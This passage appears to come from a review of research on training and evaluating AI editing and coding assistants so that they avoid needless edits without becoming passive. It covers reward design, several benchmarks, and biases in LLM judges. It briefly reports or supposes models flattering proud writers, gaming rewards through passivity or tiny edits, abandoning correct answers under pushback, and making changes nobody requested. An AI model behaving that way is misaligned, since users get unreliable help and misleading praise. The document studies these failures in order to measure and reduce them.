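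The reward includes equal penalties for giving up a right answer and for refusing a valid objection. If the first answer was right and the objection wrong, the model scores 2.4 for keeping its answer and 0.5 for replacing it with a wrong one. If the first answer was wrong and the objection right, it scores 1.4 for accepting the objection and −0.5 for refusing it. In both cases, the right choice scores 1.9 points more than the wrong one. These totals assume that the model's judgment of the objection matches its final answer. Abbasloo and Cheng warn that penalizing only the loss of right answers would make a model less willing to correct its mistakes.

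They tested two models on 327 questions, with objections from 17 sources.

| | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Gemma-2 9B, before | Gemma-2 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer against a wrong objection | 53.3% | 88.9% | 25.1% | 89.5% |
| Corrected a wrong answer after a right objection | 84.1% | 53.3% | 93.2% | 55.4% |

The share of correct final answers rose by 12.3 percentage points for Qwen and 15.4 for Gemma. But both models also rejected many more valid objections, so some of the improvement could come simply from rejecting more objections, valid or not.

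Multiplying the odds that a model keeps a right answer by the odds that it corrects a wrong one measures how well it distinguishes good objections from bad ones. A model that is equally likely to change right and wrong answers scores 1, however rarely it changes either. Qwen's score rose from 6.0 to 9.1 and Gemma's from 4.6 to 10.6, so the training also made both models better at telling good and bad objections apart.

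Penalizing a model for spoiling right answers wasn't enough alone. In one comparison, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a second attempt at each question and penalized it for abandoning a right answer, but never challenged its answers during training. When they later did, it abandoned a right answer on 15.0% of all questions, compared with 10.3% for the original model and 1.0% for the full method. The figure was 12.2% for SCoRe, an earlier method for training self-correction. Training evidently needs to include the kind of pressure the model will meet. For an editing assistant, that would mean training on finished drafts with the request "please improve this", as well as on faulty ones. But these were small models answering questions with checkable answers, and a request for improvement is a different kind of pressure from a counterargument.

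### How training for restraint can go wrong

A model can learn to make tiny edits that don't fix the bug. Zhu and colleagues repeated their comparison with exactly one bug in each program. The untrained model passed 74.5% of the tests with an excess of 0.089. DPO cut the excess to 0.013, but the pass rate fell to 64.0%. Reinforcement learning kept the pass rate at 75.3% with an excess of 0.024. A likely reason is that DPO compared only repairs that had passed, so it never directly taught the model to avoid failure, while reinforcement learning subtracted points for every failed repair.

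A reward that looks fair can also make a model passive. On FixedBench's partly fixed programs, GPT-5.4 mini solved only about 23% of the tasks in which it edited the code. With *s* at 0.23, the threshold under the simple 0-or-1 score is 0.81. A model trained on that score would do best to leave such a program alone even if it were 75% sure of a fault. Reporting the suspected fault would help the user much more, so developers should give some credit for an accurate report without a fix.

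Rewarding a model for people's approval risks teaching it to flatter. Someone told that a weak draft is "ready to send" may rate the reply highly, so the model could learn to recommend no changes when a writer seems proud of the work. This is a conjecture, because the experiments on grammar, code and objections all scored models against known answers.

Training on cases with known answers is also a good defence. Developers could take abstracts that an experienced editor considers finished, plant a contradiction in half of the copies, and have the simulated author sound proud or worried at random. The author's mood would then be unrelated to whether the abstract needed a change. But this works only for faults that developers can plant, so it wouldn't teach a model whether a slightly dull sentence is good enough.

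### Training compared with prompting

Prompting can match training when the user knows what to ask for. With Karpo and Chernodub's best prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well as a larger Gemma 2 model that Staruch and colleagues had trained for grammar correction. On coding tasks, asking Qwen3-14B for the "smallest-possible patch" cut its excess editing by more than two thirds and slightly raised its pass rate. Prompting also costs almost nothing and is easy to reverse.

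However, a prompt may change how often a model acts without improving its judgment. One can score judgment on FixedBench by multiplying the odds that a model leaves resolved code alone by the odds that it edits partly fixed code. A model that ignored the state of the code would score 1. Permission to change nothing raised the score from 0.45 to 0.53 for GPT-5.4 mini and from 0.77 to 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but both models stayed below 1, and the increases were small enough to be chance. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for answering questions, partly because the partly fixed programs contain harder bugs. But Abbasloo and Cheng did improve their models' ability to discriminate, which permission in a prompt didn't clearly do.

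ETH SRI therefore considers prompting a stopgap. Its researchers also argue that an agent meant to work without close supervision shouldn't need a person to remind it to check whether a change is necessary.

Training is practical for developers, though not for most users. One run of Zhu and colleagues' reinforcement learning on the 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours on eight graphics processors. But a model with a strong general preference for small edits could frustrate someone who wants a thorough rewrite. LoRA might help, because its extra weights are separate from the original model. A developer could switch them on for "fix this bug" and off for a redesign, if the assistant can tell which the user wants.

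## Measuring restraint without rewarding inaction

A developer who trains or prompts an assistant to edit less still has to find out whether it has become more careful or only more passive. Many common scoring methods can't distinguish between the two.

### Why one score misleads

An assistant that never edits scores 100% on finished drafts and 0% on faulty ones. An assistant that edits everything and always fixes the fault gets the reverse. Their overall scores therefore depend on the mix of drafts in the test. If 80% of the drafts are finished, the assistant that never edits scores 80% and beats a careful one that gets 75% of both kinds right. If 80% are faulty, the assistant that edits everything scores 80% and also beats the careful one.

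If finished and faulty drafts are given equal weight, the score no longer depends on how many of each the test contains. But if every edit to a faulty draft succeeds, an assistant that always edits scores 50%, the same as one that never edits and, on average, one that decides by tossing a coin. F<sub>0.5</sub>, the usual score for grammar correction, can't credit an editor for leaving a single sound text alone. A test therefore needs to report at least two rates: the share of finished drafts that the assistant changes and the share of faulty drafts in which it misses the fault.

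### Three versions of the same draft

These rates are hard to compare if the finished and faulty drafts differ in other ways. FixedBench's partly fixed programs, for example, probably contain harder bugs than its resolved ones did. A better test uses *matched sets*, in which each item comes in several versions that differ only in their faults.

Suppose every item has a finished version and a faulty one, and an assistant gets credit only if it leaves the finished version alone and repairs the faulty one. An assistant that never edits scores zero, as does one that always edits. An assistant that edits a random share *e* of versions, regardless of their state, gets both right with a probability of at most *e* × (1 − *e*), which never exceeds 25%. This paired score doesn't show which version the assistant got wrong, so evaluators still need separate success rates for finished and faulty versions.

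A third version, with serious faults, tests whether the assistant adjusts the size of its edits. An assistant that only ever changes a word or two may do well on a draft with one fault but will fail on a draft that needs a new structure. An assistant that rewrites everything may repair both drafts but will change far too much of the first.

As with excess edit distance, edit size should count only when the repair succeeds. Even then, a weak model may repair only the easy items, which tend to need small edits. To deal with this, Zhu and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning only on the programs that both had repaired.

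All the versions should also come with the same supporting material. When Gloaguen and colleagues supplied a test for the already-fixed bug, correct no-change answers rose from 65.0% to 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. Supplying such a test with the finished versions alone would have made the models seem better at recognizing finished code than they were.

### How much a missed fix should count

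Choosing between two assistants, or two prompts, means weighing unnecessary edits against missed repairs. In FixedBench's results for GPT-5.4 mini, permission to change nothing raised correct no-change answers on resolved reports by 28.0 points and lowered repairs on partly fixed code by 2.4 points. It didn't reduce repairs of new bugs, so those can be left out of the comparison.

Let *r* be the number of resolved reports, *p* the number of partly fixed ones, and *k* the cost of a missed fix when a needless edit costs 1. The net benefit of permission is then

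0.280 × *r* − 0.024 × *k* × *p*

This reaches zero when *p*/*r* is 28.0 / (2.4 × *k*), or about 12/*k*. If the two errors are equally bad, permission does harm overall only when partly fixed reports outnumber resolved ones by about 12 to 1. If a missed fix is 12 times as bad as the other error, equal numbers are enough for it to do harm.

The answer also depends on what counts as a missed fix. The calculation above treats a failed repair and no repair as equally bad, since the bug remains in both cases. But wrongly leaving the code alone may be worse than a failed attempt. Permission raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left code alone by 16.3 points, and counting those cases gives a much lower break-even ratio.

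| Cost of a missed fix, *k* | Partly fixed reports per resolved report at break-even, counting lost repairs | The same, counting programs wrongly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

These ratios are rough. The repair rates on partly fixed code were 5.3% without permission and 2.9% with it, with 95% margins of error of 3.6 and 2.8 points. If the two runs are independent, the 95% interval for the effect of permission runs from a loss of 7.0 points to a gain of 2.2. A loss of 7.0 points would lower the first break-even ratio from 12 to 4. Any gain would mean that permission never does harm by this count.

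The real mix of reports is also not well known. Cavalcanti and colleagues (2013), whom Gloaguen and colleagues cite, found that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports, but some of those duplicates may concern bugs that are still open. A team would have to count its own reports to learn its mix.

### Code that needs no change

Any measure of restraint depends on knowing which work is finished. For code, researchers usually rely on tests, but a program can still pass its tests after an edit that changed far more than the user wanted.

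Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, audited two benchmarks in which models edit code on instruction. EDIT-Bench takes its 108 problems from real programming sessions, and experienced programmers wrote the 105 problems in CanItEdit. The audit ran the tests for 91 EDIT-Bench problems and found 39 in which the tests exercised less than three quarters of the edited lines. Of those 39 sets of tests, 59% would miss a change outside the requested edit. In one problem, the tests count how many layers of a certain type a neural network has, so a model could add the layers, silently alter other settings and still pass. (A model did the first round of labelling, so the percentage is approximate.)

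Models do make such changes. On one problem that required a new function to save a table, 5 of the 12 best models also removed the existing function that printed it.

CanItEdit's tests are much stronger. They typically run all of the code, compared with 40% for EDIT-Bench, and each set must fail before the edit and pass after it. Tests can also reject good work. All 40 models failed the same 15 EDIT-Bench problems, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur traced the failures on 11 of them to the benchmark itself. One test required 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² to equal 5, so seven models failed it for correctly rejecting that sum.

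Developers can write extra tests for behaviour that must stay the same. They can also compare the code before and after, as FixedBench does, which catches every change but can't show which changes were needless.

### Does edit size match what people mind?

Comparing the two versions also gives the size of an edit, and Zhu and colleagues checked whether their measure, excess edit distance, matches what developers care about. Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of repairs. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same program and passed its tests, and the developers didn't know which models had written them. For each pair, they chose which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code.

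The measure agreed with the majority of developers in 94.8% of cases on ease of review and 96.9% on faithfulness. These percentages exclude pairs that the majority called a tie or that had no majority, so they leave out some of the hardest comparisons. Still, a measure of added complexity agreed with the same developers only 72.7% and 69.2% of the time, so the high agreement isn't just a result of easy pairs. Another limitation is that the developers were acquaintances of the researchers.

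The experiment supports using edit distance to compare two working repairs of short functions. It didn't include prose, where edit distance is a poorer guide to harm. Deleting "not" from an abstract changes one word and reverses a claim, while moving a sentence is a larger edit that may change nothing important. A test on prose therefore needs a separate check for changes in meaning.

### Prose that needs no change

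Prose has no test suite, so researchers need another way to establish that a text is finished. They can plant errors in it, ask experts or use published work.

When researchers plant errors, they know exactly what needs fixing. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, put 90 mistakes into copies of five scientific papers, and their GPT-5-based checker found 60.0% of them. But planting errors well takes work. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of financial documents, a model screened the planted errors and five experts checked those that remained, partly because one planted error can create others. Scoring is also difficult, because a model may describe the right error in different words. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark built from scientific papers, measures how similar the wording is and also uses a model to judge whether the two descriptions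 match.

The larger weakness of using planted errors to measure restraint is that removing the planted error doesn't guarantee a finished text. If the original has a fault that nobody noticed, an assistant that fixes it will seem to have made a needless edit.

Published text can also need changes. Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, such as wrong formulas. People examined 316 of these flags and confirmed 83.2%. The sample came from papers with at least one potentially serious flag, so the rate may differ for other papers. Most of the mistakes were minor.

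Experts could judge whether a text is finished, but they often disagree. In *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2022), three professional editors revised the same 64 documents. Their agreement rate was only about 0.3 on where to edit, but about 0.8 on the type of edit when they chose the same place. People disagree even about grammar. *Czech Grammar Error Correction with a Large and Diverse Corpus* (2022) compares how often a second person accepted sentences that someone had already corrected. The rates were about 83% for Czech, 80% for Russian, 70% for Ukrainian and 63% for English.

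Even at the highest of these acceptance rates, few texts would count as finished. If a second reader accepts each sentence 83% of the time, and the judgments are independent, an eight-sentence abstract passes unchanged only 23% of the time. Most of these objections may be small. In *UA-GEC* (2021), a second proofreader changed 25% to 36% of the already corrected Ukrainian sentences, but made only one to three changes per hundred words.

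The instructions given to experts matter at least as much as the choice of experts. In *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), people left 26.2% of translated sentences unmarked when asked to mark errors, but only 0.29% unchanged when asked to edit. Someone who wants to know whether an abstract is finished should therefore ask experts to mark what would hurt the application, not to edit the abstract.

None of these methods is enough alone, but researchers can combine them. Experts can select texts in which they find nothing that needs fixing, and researchers can then plant known faults in copies of those texts.

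### Using models as judges

Experts are expensive, so researchers often use a model to judge whether an edit improved a text. Features unrelated to quality affect the model's judgments.

To test whether the order of two answers affects a language model's verdict, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the answers and measured the share of verdicts that changed beyond what chance would explain. Among judges from 2024, the share was 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o. It was at most 6% for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The effect is smaller in the newer models but hasn't disappeared, and asking for a verdict in both orders is an easy precaution.

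Padding used to help an answer, but when Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, all five of the 2026 judges chose the worse one more often. However, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four other judges favoured longer answers, by 5.9 to 11.2 percentage points. Both findings could be right, since padding adds only words while a naturally longer answer may contain more information. Because judges can favour or penalize length, researchers should check the judge they use.

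**Novelty.** *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) labelled one of two answers as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, the 2025 label made an answer 9 to 71 percentage points more likely to win, depending on the judge. The judges mentioned the label in at most 5% of their explanations, so reading the explanations wouldn't have exposed the bias. The judges were older models, and "revised" may have a weaker effect than a 75-year gap, but the result is still a good reason to hide from judges which version came first.

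A filename alone can change the score a model gives a text. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three 2026 models score four of his own texts under different filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude". The same text's average score varied by up to 0.85 points out of 10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.68 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.39 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The effects differed between texts and partly cancelled out, so the average bias can be small even when errors on individual drafts are large.

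Popov also had the three companies' models write 90 texts and removed the labels. Two judges scored texts by their own company's model higher than expected, GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.34 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 0.55, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own company's texts 0.28 points lower. A developer should therefore not rely on a judge from the same company as the assistant.

AI judges can also reward style instead of quality. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared 504 scientific papers with versions rewritten to sound more confident. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 gave the confident versions higher scores than the originals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave them lower scores, and two other models showed no clear difference. If a judge scores confident wording higher, an assistant could gain points just by removing hedges such as "perhaps."

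### Asking the judge a better question

Researchers should include the original draft among the options, unlabeled and in a random position, and let the judge answer that there is no real difference. They can also include some pairs of identical texts. A judge that often picks a winner between identical texts will probably also find improvements in edits that made none.

Repeating each question shows how much of a result is chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts on one set of questions when Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompt again. If swapping the order of two texts changes 15% of a judge's verdicts and repetition alone changes 9%, about 6 points are due to the swap.

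A consistent judge can still be wrong. Tev1 4B, a small model built to choose between options without writing text, gave the same verdict every time a question was repeated, but changed 24% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Averaging many of its verdicts in one order would leave this bias in place and make the result look more certain. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) therefore checks repeatability, order and length separately.

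The wording of the prompt can also affect how many errors a model reports. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the errors in 123 short passages. When the prompt overstated the number of errors by two, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors than when it understated the number by two. When told to find six errors in a passage that had four, GPT-4o reported one real error and invented five, including four spaces that weren't there. The stated number hardly affected the two Gemini models, but they reported too few errors in every condition.

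Even when the prompt didn't suggest a number of errors, GPT-5.4 reported about 12 in passages that averaged five. When Yang told the models the true number, a score based on counts rose by 0.22 on average, while a score based on the actual corrections rose by only 0.04. A test should therefore match each reported error to a place in the text instead of only counting errors.

The same caution applies to requests for edits. FixedBench's four prompts changed GPT-5.4 mini's behaviour so much that a result from one is a poor guide to the others. Researchers should use several wordings and report each separately, because an average would hide how much the assistant's behaviour depends on permission.

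Human judges should see the original and the edited version together, because examining one first can bias their choice. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers examined one version of a research abstract, then chose among three. They tended to avoid the version they had examined first, perhaps because they had noticed more of its faults. They also preferred abstracts that a model had edited (45%) to those written entirely by people or by a model (27% to 28% each), so a test must allow for the possibility that an edit improved the text.

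### A test for grant abstracts

A developer could compare assistants on abstracts like the researcher's as follows:

1. Collect abstracts that meet the funder's rules, along with the full applications. Three experienced reviewers separately mark anything that could hurt the application, including facts that don't match it. Keep 100 abstracts in which nobody marks anything.
2. Make two faulty copies of each. One has a single planted fault, such as 400 patients in one sentence and 40 in another. The other has five, such as a missing method, an unsupported causal claim and a length of 212 words. A fourth reviewer checks that the faults are real and that planting them created no others.
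3. Send each version to the assistant in a new conversation, three times with each of three requests: "Please improve this", "Can you make this better?" and "Please improve this if it needs it". This gives 2,700 replies per assistant.
4. On the finished abstracts, count any change to the text as a needless edit, unless a reviewer who doesn't know which assistant made it finds that it fixed a real fault. Comments that leave the text alone don't count.
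5. On the faulty abstracts, record whether the assistant fixed, reported or missed each planted fault. Reporting the two sample sizes counts as a success, because the assistant can't tell which is right.
6. For successful repairs, count the words changed beyond those that the repair needed, and have a reviewer check whether any other claim changed.
7. Show the finished abstracts and their edited versions to judges from three companies, without labels and twice in each order. Reviewers examine a sample of the verdicts and every case in which the judges disagree. If the reviewers clearly prefer the edited versions of an abstract, it probably wasn't finished, so remove it from the results for every assistant.

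The developer should run the same test on a program that returns every abstract unchanged and on an assistant told to rewrite everything. The results for one request might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Assistant | Needless edits | Missed fixes, one fault | Missed fixes, five faults | Extra words changed per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns everything unchanged | 0% | 100% | 100% | none |
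| Rewrites everything | 100% | 10% | 15% | 110 |
| Edits when it finds a fault | 15% | 20% | 25% | 8 |

With 100 abstracts, the 15% figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. Asking three times about each abstract reduces this only a little, because replies to the same abstract tend to be alike. The developer should therefore calculate the margin from the number of abstracts, not the number of replies.

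Suppose half of the abstracts that users submit are finished and half have one fault. For every 100 abstracts, the weighted error total is 50 + 5*k* for the assistant that rewrites everything and 7.5 + 10*k* for the selective one, where *k* is how many times worse a missed fix is than a needless edit. The selective assistant is better as long as *k* is below 8.5. Missing a contradiction that could lose the grant may well be more than 8.5 times as bad as a needless edit that only takes a few minutes to check. But a rewrite that changes a claim does much more harm, so the developer should count harmful edits separately, using the reviewers' findings from the last step. For birthday messages, *k* might be below 0.2, in which case the program that changes nothing would do best.
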